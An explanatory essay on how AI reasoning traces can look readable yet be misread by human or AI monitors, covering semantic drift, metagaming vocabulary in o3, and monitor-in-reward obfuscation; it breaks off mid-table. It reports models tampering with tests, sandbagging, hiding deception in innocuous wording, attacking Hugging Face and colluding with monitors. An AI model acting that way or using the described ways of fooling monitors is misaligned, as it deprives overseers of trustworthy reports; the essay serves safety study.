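# Chains of thought that look readable but are misunderstood: how it could happen and how it could be detected

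## What a chain of thought is, and how a readable one can be misunderstood

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. For example, a model fixing a bug may write several pages about what the program does and which repairs might work before it changes the code. Researchers also call this text a reasoning trace, or just a trace. It usually looks like the notes of a person thinking on paper, and the companies that build AI systems read it to learn what a system is about to do and why. Other models do much of this reading. A model that checks traces or actions for misbehaviour is called a monitor.

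A misread trace is one that its reader, whether a person or a model, finds coherent but interprets wrongly. This can happen because training has changed what some of the words mean, or because the plan depends on an idea the reader has never encountered.

### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the sequence so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the same computation on the longer sequence, so everything the model writes becomes part of its later input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes this as a recursion in which x(n+1) = TF(x(1), …, x(n)), x(n+2) = TF(x(1), …, x(n+1)), and so on until the answer is complete. Here x(i) is the i-th token, and TF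 is the network together with the rule for picking a token.

Nearly all leading models use a transformer, a network that passes data up through a stack of layers. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Within a pass, each layer processes the whole sequence in parallel but can build only on the layers below it. The number of layers, which the designers choose in advance, therefore limits how many steps in a pass can depend on one another, however hard the question is.

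Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, explains the consequence with mental arithmetic. Someone multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in their head soon gets 8,734 × 2 = 17,468, and then has to remember that number while working out 8,734 × 90. Scratch paper removes the need to remember it. A chain of thought does the same for a transformer. The model writes a result from its top layer into the text, and the next pass reads it back in at the bottom layer.

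Li and colleagues proved that writing intermediate steps lets a transformer solve harder problems. Without these steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided its internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as composing a series of permutations, where each result feeds the next. A few layers were enough with a chain of thought, but without one the networks needed many layers or failed. The theorem concerns what a network could compute with suitable weights, and it doesn't require the intermediate tokens to be words that a person would understand.

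Measurements on working models fit this account. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three open models on the same questions twice, once with room for only a short answer and once with room for 2,048 tokens of reasoning. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 91.1% with the extra room. On ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions, it scored 90.5% both ways, though its training data may have included some of those questions. The theorem that motivated the study applies only to impossibly long prompts, so these results support the general idea but don't test the theorem.

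How much reasoning fits between one written token and the next? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a system can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. They treat the system as a circuit of simple operations such as additions and multiplications, mark the points that count as interpretable (for an ordinary model, its tokens), and look for the longest path between marked points. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition takes the shallowest:

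Depth(f) = min over circuits C ( max over paths P in C ( Length(P) ) )

Here C ranges over circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of network parameters, which rules out giant lookup tables. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth across the marked points. Searching every circuit is infeasible, so the three researchers calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to this bound on the longest hidden path. If the model passed vectors from step to step instead of tokens, the depth would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

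The result depends on what one marks as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that developers can apply before training starts. Roughly, a token counts as interpretable if the model learned its meaning in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict human text. Redwood Research, the organisation behind the proposal, explains that a chain of thought that becomes garbled in later training does not raise the depth. The figure is also the same whether readers misunderstand every trace or understand them all. The measure is useful for bounding how much reasoning can bypass the text, but it does not test whether readers understand the text correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a check that text looks coherent "just a sanity check".

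The argument from serial computation has another gap, because a task may require written steps even when the particular consideration a reader cares about does not. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, illustrate this with a medical diagnosis. The model may need to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but the patient's age may then sway the diagnosis within a single forward pass, so age need never appear in the chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become dependable only where the consideration itself takes many consecutive passes, and they assume that the text is legible and that training does not pressure the model to hide the consideration.

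### Why developers came to read traces

After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests or the number matches the known answer. A careful derivation in plain English therefore earns the same reward as a page of private shorthand if both end in the right number.

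Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw an opportunity to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. Their position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and it set much of the agenda for later work. Training pushes a model's ordinary output to look helpful and harmless. Outcome-based training doesn't directly put this pressure on the trace, so the trace may contain things the output would not, such as an intention to misbehave.

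They give two reasons why reading traces might work. On hard tasks, a model has to externalise some of its reasoning, for the reasons about depth given above. On easier tasks, it often does so out of habit. This is a weaker basis for reading traces, because training can change a habit. As evidence, they cite models that wrote "Let's hack" when they exploited flaws in their tests, and a model that followed instructions planted on a web page and wrote that it was transferring money because the website told it to. Researchers had also used traces to find faulty tests and to spot models that pretended to have acceptable goals.

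Korbak and colleagues derive from this what they call the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought". The claim about working memory follows from the architecture, while the claim about understanding rests on pretraining, since a model that has learned to predict human text will tend to use words as humans do. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model could in principle give its tokens "completely different meanings that we are unable to decode", and that heavier outcome-based training might make chains of thought less like ordinary English. Most of the disagreement about misread chains of thought is over how long models keep using words as humans do under such training, which is an empirical question.

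Developers have since come to depend much more on traces. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*). OpenAI has stated that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the attack if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). By September the company was monitoring all tool-using traffic of its new model, including traces, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document published with the release. The card also reports a substantial fall in how well monitors could identify misbehaviour from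 Astra's traces.

### Understood, unreadable, latent and misread

When a model writes "let's hack" and then rewrites the tests so that its broken code passes, a reader who takes the trace to mean that the model is cheating has understood it. A reader can understand a trace in this sense without a full account of the computation, as long as they are right about the property in question, in this case whether the model cheated.

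Other traces are obviously hard to read. Andresen quotes phrases such as "synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and reports that in its traces "watchers" apparently stands for human overseers and "fudge" for sabotage. Some combinations of words can't be interpreted at all. Readers of such text know they are missing information, so a developer can count the unreadable passages, treat those runs with suspicion, or change the training.

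In latent reasoning, the model passes vectors rather than text from one step to the next, so there is nothing to read. COCONUT, an experimental design, feeds the network's final internal state directly back in as the next input. A looped transformer runs data through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Redwood Research calculates that a thousand steps of COCONUT would have a thousand times the opaque depth of a single pass, whereas a looped transformer may be only moderately deeper than a normal one. Kahn reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that it had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible, and Davies and Bearman note that the company has not categorically confirmed the report. Developers know their own models' architecture, and if it replaces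 text with vectors or allows more computation between tokens, they have reason to be cautious even before reading the chain of thought.

A misread trace gives them none. It is fluent and on topic, and it supports a definite interpretation. Any check that looks only at how easily a person can follow the text will pass it. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish a score of just this kind, a rating of how easily a human can follow the reasoning, and it would register the decay of o3's prose into jargon. It would give a misread trace full marks. (They ask separately for measures of faithfulness, meaning how far a trace reflects the process that produced the answer, and those could catch part of the problem.)

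In a mild example from OpenAI's tests, Astra's traces often described a workaround as normal code modularization on coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote more plainly of bypassing the constraint. When OpenAI compared short traces of equal length, monitors did worse on Astra's than on Sol's. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to the monitor's threshold for calling a trace suspicious and part of it to Astra's softer wording, which it did not take as proof of deliberate concealment. It could make this diagnosis because a separate grader had already established which runs cheated; without those labels, the passages would have looked like ordinary descriptions of modularization.

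### From checkable cases to decisions

Suppose a company trains a new agent and wants to know whether to trust it. The people reading its chains of thought start with cases where they can check their interpretations. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, for example, a monitor answers a question about a run, and the testers compare its answer with a known label. In some tests they plant a hint in the prompt and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the result. In others they set a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve and ask which steps the model took. From such cases, readers develop rules of thumb. They might learn that "let me verify this" comes before a genuine check, and that a run that goes wrong usually contains a remark about getting around the rules.

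They then apply the same rules to runs that have no labels, where traces matter most and interpretations of them are hardest to test. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. If a model does poor work on safety research, its actions alone may not reveal whether it lacked the ability or held back, so the trace is supposed to show which.

The readers find nothing alarming, so the company releases the agent or gives it wider access. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers weigh monitorability when they decide whether to train or deploy a model, and suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability declined. For Astra, OpenAI based its confidence mainly on alignment evaluations, with monitoring as an extra layer, so the release did not depend on traces alone. But such evaluations also use readings of traces. Apollo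 Research, an outside evaluator, counted the runs in which Astra's trace expressed awareness of being tested (41.1% at one setting, 50.6% at another) and concluded, partly for that reason, that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were weak evidence. If Apollo had misread those passages, it would also have been wrong to discount the low rates as it did.

Once the agent is in use, little reveals the mistake. A misread run isn't flagged, so nobody investigates it or gives it a label that could correct the readers' rules. Meanwhile, clean-looking traces accumulate and seem to confirm those rules.

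This can happen only if an interpretation that holds on the cases testers can check fails on others. There is a fair argument that it usually will not fail, because the same network writes both sets of traces with the same vocabulary, and the habits it learned from human text persist outside the tests. This argument seems strong for tasks that resemble the tests, but progressively weaker for work that no one knows how to grade. Checkable tasks are not a random sample. They tend to be checkable because they have a single right answer or few routes to it, and long, open-ended work has neither. Training may also continue after readers have formed their rules for interpreting the traces.

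### How a reading can fail

A wrong interpretation can have several different causes.

- Words in the trace may no longer mean what they mean in ordinary English, because their use shifted during training (semantic drift).
- Training may have rewarded the text for pleasing its readers, so that it reads well for reasons unconnected with the computation behind it.
- The trace may leave out a consideration that shaped the answer.
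- A step may have no effect on the result, or an effect other than the one its wording suggests.
- The text may carry further reasoning beneath an innocent surface, which researchers call encoded or steganographic reasoning. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra cannot do this.
- The trace may be accurate and complete, and turn on ideas that its reader lacks the competence to follow.

Incompetence on the reader's side differs from the other causes because the reader can draw the wrong conclusion even when every word has its usual meaning and every step does its stated work. *But some AIs partly think in English*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of scientists in the year 1100 with Einstein's notes. The example doesn't quite fit misread traces, because those scientists would have known at once that they couldn't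 understand the notes, whereas a misread trace seems readable.

A second example on the same page comes closer. A model writes that certain parameters describe its situation, that it will apply certain metrics, and that it will take whichever action rates highest. That action involves deceiving the people in charge, but the words "lie" and "cheat" never appear. A reader looking for an intention to deceive would see only optimisation, which is an accurate description of the text. To see the deception, the reader would have to work through the calculation and recognise that the chosen action is deceptive, which takes something close to the model's own skill at the task.

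The missing idea can be an ordinary fact. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers might write, "Move the logging service to the spare cluster, where the load is lowest." A reader who doesn't know that the spare cluster erases its disks every night will understand the sentence but see only a sensible use of spare capacity, while a reader who knows this will also realize that the audit records are about to be erased.

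A reader can also misunderstand a chain of thought because it is long. One of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model had obtained the user's consent before taking an action that required it. The monitor missed two violations by GPT-5.6 Sol because it lost track of details in long traces, such as whether approval came before or after the code ran. Two cases is a very small sample. In the coding tests, the same weakness caused false alarms when the monitor mistook temporary hacks, which the model later removed, for real ones.

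How well a trace serves oversight thus depends on who reads it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) makes this point about monitors that read models' reasoning on physics questions at the edge of what current models can do. The study uses mistakes that models really make, because planted flaws may not resemble them. A monitorability score therefore applies to a particular model and reader, and it can fall when the model improves and the reader stays the same. Monitors are often weaker than the models they read. Korbak and colleagues observed in 2025 that most earlier work had used less capable models as monitors, and OpenAI monitored the Astra tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor model.

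The obvious remedy is a more capable monitor. Korbak and colleagues suggest monitors that reason at length or question the agent. A monitor as capable as the agent would misunderstand less, but it would again raise the question of whether the monitor can be trusted, since Davies and Bearman list collusion between monitor and model among documented failures. Another option is to train the agent to explain itself more simply. That may help with ideas that have a simple explanation, but it would reward text for its effect on readers.

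How dangerous this is today depends on the task. The reader's competence is probably not the weakest point for routine agent tasks, because any monitor understands what stealing passwords and deleting files are, and following an argument often takes less skill than finding it. It may well be the weakest point for research that few people can judge.

### What misreading does to the odds

Suppose that 200 of an agent's 10,000 runs (2%) are bad, and that a reader flags 95% of the bad runs and 5% of the 9,800 good ones. Then suppose that misreading cuts detection of bad runs to 50% while everything else stays the same.

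| | 95% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs with a flag | 190 | 100 |
| Bad runs without a flag | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs with a flag | 490 | 490 |
| Good runs without a flag | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Probability that an unflagged run is bad | 10 / 9,320 ≈ 0.11% | 100 / 9,410 ≈ 1.06% |

If a share b of runs are bad, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the probability that an unflagged run is bad is b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]. When bad runs are rare, a fall in detection from 95% to 50% raises this probability almost tenfold, because the share of bad runs missed rises from 5% to 50%.

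A developer who watched only the number of flags would hardly notice. The number drops from 680 to 590, which could also happen if the model had become slightly better behaved.

A reader can have a detection rate of only 50% even if it understands many of the bad runs. Suppose it understands the traces of half the bad runs and catches 95% of those, while the other half read exactly like good runs, so it flags them only at the false-alarm rate of 5%. The average is 50%. If the developer builds its test set only from cases it understands well, every bad run in the set comes from the understood half, and the measured detection rate is 95%. A larger test set of the same kind would give the same rate with a smaller margin of error. If the company had decided to accept at most one bad run in 500 unflagged ones, or 0.2%, it would approve the agent based on that test and then operate it at more than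 five times the limit.

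## How words in a trace can change meaning during training

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, when an attempt scores above average, the training algorithm raises the probability of every token in it, including tokens that didn't contribute to the result. For example, if a model happens to call the hidden tests "the scoreboard" in a run that passes, training makes it slightly more likely to use that phrase again.

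The update also changes how the network responds to the phrase when it reads it back. The same network writes and reads the trace, so the phrase's use and its effect can shift together without lowering the reward. In conversation, someone who uses "scoreboard" in a private sense has a reason to stop, because listeners misunderstand them.

### Habits that training leaves behind

Many developers also subtract some reward for long traces, since every token costs money. This favours dropped verbs and abbreviations, which readers then have to expand correctly. The effect may be weaker than it seems, though. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer who has read hundreds of traces from open models, examined the shorthand that DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model trained with a length penalty, used on logic puzzles about animals. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage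 took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. Shorthand that training had shaped for brevity would be unlikely to make the text longer, so 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people jot notes. If so, the shorthand should be easier for readers to interpret, because they are used to human notes.

Training can also preserve text that no longer affects the model's answer. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. The trained model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, but it decided almost as accurately when an experimenter made it answer immediately. The reasoning had become vestigial. It had appeared in successful runs early on, so training reinforced it, and nothing later removed it. A phrase like "checking the applicant's income" could persist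 long after income stopped affecting the decision, and a reader would still think the model had checked it. A length penalty would probably remove some of this text but also lead to more shorthand.

Wording can shift even when the reward doesn't target it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that adding two measures of reasoning quality to the reward produced traces with more concrete steps and calculations but less varied language.

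A new model can also inherit odd word usage, because developers often train it on text that an older model wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The reward applied only when that personality was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Goblins then appeared in the data that OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never launched with the personality. This case involved answers rather than traces, and the word kept its meaning. Users noticed the goblins and complained, but they would not complain about a slow shift in the meaning of an ordinary word in traces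 they never see.

### New vocabulary in o3's training

The best evidence of such a shift comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They examined saved versions of a model from part of o3's reinforcement learning, when OpenAI was training for capabilities and had not yet begun safety training. They studied "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fill in a maintenance log is metagaming if it reasons about how someone will score the log.

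Metagaming became more common as training went on. In alignment evaluations, the share of runs with one form of it, remarks that the task looked like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6%, though OpenAI was not training on such tasks. In one test scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five test scenarios. The model rarely used these words early in this stage but used them more often later, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever or whatever was grading the run. "Redwood" became more common than "OpenAI", reaching about 0.35 uses per thousand tokens of reasoning in one scenario. The name belongs to Redwood Research, but the model seemed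 to use it for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation.

That last habit has already led to a doubtful reading. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes worked out that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to groups such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model may have been right, because "Redwood" could have come to mean something like "safety testers". If so, a reader who accepts METR's account will underestimate how much the model knew about its situation.

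The two researchers looked for these words by comparing word frequencies in traces with those in ordinary web text. This method easily picks out extreme cases, such as "overshadow", which Schoen and colleagues had earlier found up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as on the web. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" are much less conspicuous, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot their new use. Schoen has since said that o3's well-known strings of repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", come mostly from the later safety training. On this account, the less noticeable change in meaning came from capability training.

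Some of this trend may be a change of topic rather than semantic drift. A model that reasons more about graders will need more words for them, and "scoreboard" is a fair metaphor for a grader. A literal reading of the trace is wrong in either case, but the distinction matters for predicting whether people will be able to understand later traces. A careful reader can work out a metaphor because it stays close to the word's original meaning, whereas a word that keeps drifting may come to mean something no reader would guess.

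A change in vocabulary could also distort measurements of metagaming. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, the measured rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons or had stopped writing the old ones down. A grader would also report less metagaming if it failed to recognise new terms for oversight, though this couldn't explain the fall in misbehaviour.

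### What "illusions" might mean

In another scenario, the model has privately answered a survey that will decide what powers it receives. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrade if they look too power-seeking. One trace from this scenario contains the words "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". One researcher who looked at published examples thought "illusion" referred to an earlier mistake in the model's reasoning. Schoen disagreed strongly. He thought the word's use varied widely with context, and recalled that he and his colleagues had spent a great deal of time arguing over what the model meant. The word may also have had no meaning.

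The question hardly matters in that trace, because the model also writes that it only cares about its grade. Often a trace will contain no such clue. Suppose a coding agent has drafted a report on how thoroughly it tested a program, and its trace reads, "The coverage summary makes illusions. Shorten it and submit."

| If "illusions" means | The agent has written that | A monitor should conclude that |
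|---|---|---|
| deception | the summary misleads people, and it will submit a shorter version anyway | the agent may be hiding gaps in its testing |
| an earlier mistake | the draft contains an error, which it will cut | the agent checks its own work |
| nothing | it will shorten the summary | the trace is no evidence either way |

If the word appeared this way in 40 of 1,000 runs, one evaluator would report a deception rate of 4% and another would report 40 cases of honest self-correction. Comparing the draft with the final report would help settle individual cases.

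Readers could also learn the wrong meaning from cases they can check. o3's unusual words are more frequent in its traces on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in alignment tests. Most failures on science questions are honest mistakes. Someone who learned the word "illusions" from those traces might well conclude that it meant "error", find that this meaning fitted almost everywhere, and then apply it to a run in which the model was deceiving a safety board.

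### A controlled test in small models

OpenAI's training runs involve many undisclosed choices, so they cannot show which one changed the words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the question with three theorems and a small experiment. In their set-up, RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reward) is outcome-based training that gives a reward of 1 for the correct final answer and 0 for anything else. They compare it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions, including the reasoning.

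They define the language drift of a model π as its average divergence from human writing:

LD(π) = E over prompts x ( KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) )

Here z is a trace, y is an answer, and P is the distribution of traces and answers that people would produce. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P/π) over human-written text, so it is large when the model gives little probability to what people would write.

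The first theorem is that outcome rewards allow unlimited drift. Suppose that, for each prompt, training gradually shifts the model's probability towards the trace that humans would be least likely to write, paired with the best answer. The expected reward never falls, while the probability of every other trace approaches zero, so the divergence grows without bound. The second theorem puts a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning, because the examples are fixed and a model that moved too far from them would do worse on the training objective.

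These results concern what each method permits. The third theorem states that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this to support the view that keeping traces monitorable may reduce performance. But the result depends largely on the definition of drift, which covers answers as well as traces. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that people choose the right one 90% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the traces people write but answers wrongly only once in a thousand. Its drift is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37. At one error in a million, its drift is about 1.06, and it keeps growing as the error rate approaches zero, even though the traces stay the same.

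Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, and they count this as a change in language too. They argue that human-like traces would be wrong on a task that people can't solve, so a model that wrote such traces and still answered correctly must be interpreting them in a new way. But the model might instead write, in plain English, a correct argument that people rarely think of, and the formula would also count that as drift. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable traces reduce performance, and the study doesn't test this experimentally.

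The experiment bears on misreading more directly. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using each method with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. They then cut the traces at ten evenly spaced points, from 0% to 90% of their length, and asked other models, the readers, to predict the final answer of the model that wrote the trace. The readers had to rely on the trace because they didn't see the question. A prediction counted as a success if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In one version, the readers were three small chat models from outside the experiment. In the other, which the study calls "self-legibility", the readers were copies of the writer's base model trained by the same method with different seeds.

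The last four rows of the table give the area under the difference between the two methods. A negative number means readers predicted answers less well from traces trained by reinforcement learning.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Outside readers, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
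| Outside readers, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Sibling readers, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Sibling readers, versions of similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Llama and Gemma could barely do the task before training. Qwen could already do much of it but kept writing new questions after its answer, so around two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller therefore predicted that language would drift when a model had to discover a new skill, but not when it could use one it already had, and the results fit this prediction. The sibling results suggest that each Llama or Gemma run drifted in a different direction. If so, a second model trained on the same data might not be a good monitor of the first.

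The traces that outside readers found harder to follow were still useful to the models that wrote them. The study cut each trace off at different points and measured the probability the model gave to its eventual answer. In nearly every run, this probability rose as more of the trace became available, so the models were drawing on the text throughout. Substituting a trace of similar length from a different question lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 0.69 in one reinforcement-trained Llama run and 0.34 in one Gemma run.

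One of Llama's traces shows what a misreading could look like. In the question, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, with 30% off for new customers. The trained model writes that the dog costs $100, subtracts the discount from the cost of the dog, and correctly gives the cost of the grooming as $70. Someone who read only the trace would think the man had bought a dog for $100. It is hard to tell from one example whether "the cost of the dog" had acquired a stable new meaning, because a model this small also makes errors that happen to cancel out.

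The scores are also an imperfect measure of clarity, because a trace that leaves its decisive calculation until late will score as harder to predict even if every word is clear. The study compares two training methods with each other, so the gap could arise partly because fine-tuning on human solutions made the traces easier to follow. The link with new skills is based on one dataset and a contrast between Qwen and two weaker models. Even so, the study is evidence that outcome rewards alone, with no length penalty and no inherited traces, can lead to text that is harder for other models to use.

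### Mixed languages

In 2025, DeepSeek reported an early sign that a model's use of language can loosen during training. R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example reasoning, showed "poor readability and language mixing", mostly between English and Chinese. A reward for keeping to one language made the traces more readable but performance somewhat worse. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples.

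Foreign words have since turned up again in reasoning traces. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, more than thirty times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

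Mixed language is weak evidence of semantic drift. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, and a word that makes sense in translation has kept its meaning. 1a3orn found that one Chinese phrase in an open model's trace contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when typing Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from hurried human notes. Mixed language is also easy to notice and translate.

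### Whether drift is the default

Schoen thinks outcome-based training produces significant semantic drift unless developers prevent it, and he cites o3 and R1-Zero as evidence. He compares traces from o3's capability training to his own hasty notes, written in a shorthand that has evolved over time and that other people probably couldn't read. He doesn't claim that models will invent a new language, and he thinks there may be countermeasures that require few resources. Traces from Anthropic's Claude models read like tidy English, which he attributes to training on the traces themselves.

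1a3orn and nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer with long experience of these models, see o3 as the exception. nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other models, some more capable than o3, and finds all these traces much closer to ordinary English. nostalgebraist thinks current training leaves the style of a trace largely undetermined, so that it depends on the starting model and details of the set-up, and doesn't claim that plain English is the default. 1a3orn thinks the text a model sees just before reinforcement learning is particularly important, and suspects that OpenAI's later models write oddly because the company trained them on o3's traces. If so, o3 and its successors should count as a single piece of evidence. 1a3orn also accepts that a model may give "watchers" a special sense, but regards this as simple jargon that children could quickly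 outdo.

A study that seemed to support Schoen's side now looks much weaker. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and the Qwen model QwQ often wrote nonsense before giving a coherent answer. Cutting off the reasoning once it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models were using the illegible text. nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the R1 test through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to about 2.3, and no trace scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported 29.4% above 7. R1 also answered 40.5% of the questions correctly, up from 36.6%. A faulty server seems to have produced much of the gibberish, and Jose agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thinks that the finding about models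 using illegible text is interesting, and that other evidence supports Schoen's case.

The two sides also disagree about what should count as evidence. nostalgebraist objects that Schoen treats strange traces as support for his view and plain traces as a sign of hidden countermeasures, so that no model could count against him. Schoen answers that a model with unknown training should count for neither side. This is fair, but it leaves very few models that either side can use as evidence. Developers rarely disclose whether they rewarded or filtered traces, whether they fine-tuned on them, or which older model supplied the examples. Knowing that a developer had intervened would not be enough either, because the effects can be unexpected. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on traces during safety training, and this apparently increased repetition, which surprised both Schoen and nostalgebraist.

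To test these views, a developer could take several unrelated base models, keep out all text from earlier reasoning models, train them on the same hard tasks with outcome rewards alone, and track what selected words referred to at each stage. Schoen's view implies that meanings would drift in most of the models, while the other view implies that the result would vary with the starting model and that many would stay plain. To test inheritance, the developer could start one copy of a model on o3's traces and another on plain traces, then see whether only the first copy's language became strange. Sullivan and Koller have run something like the first experiment on a smaller scale, and their results give each view some support because Llama and Gemma drifted with no countermeasures in place, while Qwen hardly did.

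Most of the argument so far has been about how odd traces look, but a trace's appearance is a poor guide to whether its words have kept their meanings. Plain-looking traces from Gemini or Kimi are good evidence that those models lack the visible strangeness of o3, but much weaker evidence that none of their words has changed meaning as "watchers" did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that change only by extensive manual review, with access to versions of the model from several stages of training. Outsiders can read the traces of many finished open models, but they seldom have the intermediate versions. Developers have these versions and could publish the same word counts for their own models, along with an account of what training they applied to the traces.

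## What happens when training rewards a trace for how it reads

A developer who worries about drift could reward traces that read well, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. The reward can also depend on content, for example if a monitor reads each trace during training and reduces the reward whenever the text mentions cheating.

A monitor like this checks only the text. Suppose a coding agent gets 1 point if every test passes and the monitor raises no flag, and 0 otherwise. On a hard task, honest work passes 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average. Tampering with the tests always makes them pass, but it earns nothing if the trace describes the tampering and the monitor catches it. If the trace reads like ordinary debugging, tampering earns the full point. Once the agent happens to tamper and write such a trace, training will reinforce both, and anyone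 who reads the trace will think the agent is debugging.

### OpenAI puts a monitor in the reward

The first clear demonstration came from OpenAI in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They first observed the company's most advanced model of the time as it trained on coding tasks. The model discovered two cheats that worked in nearly every task: quitting the program before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that made the tests skip. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, and they used the results as labels to check a monitor, GPT-4o, which was a weaker programmer than the model it monitored.

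| | Monitor sees actions and outputs | Monitor also sees the trace |
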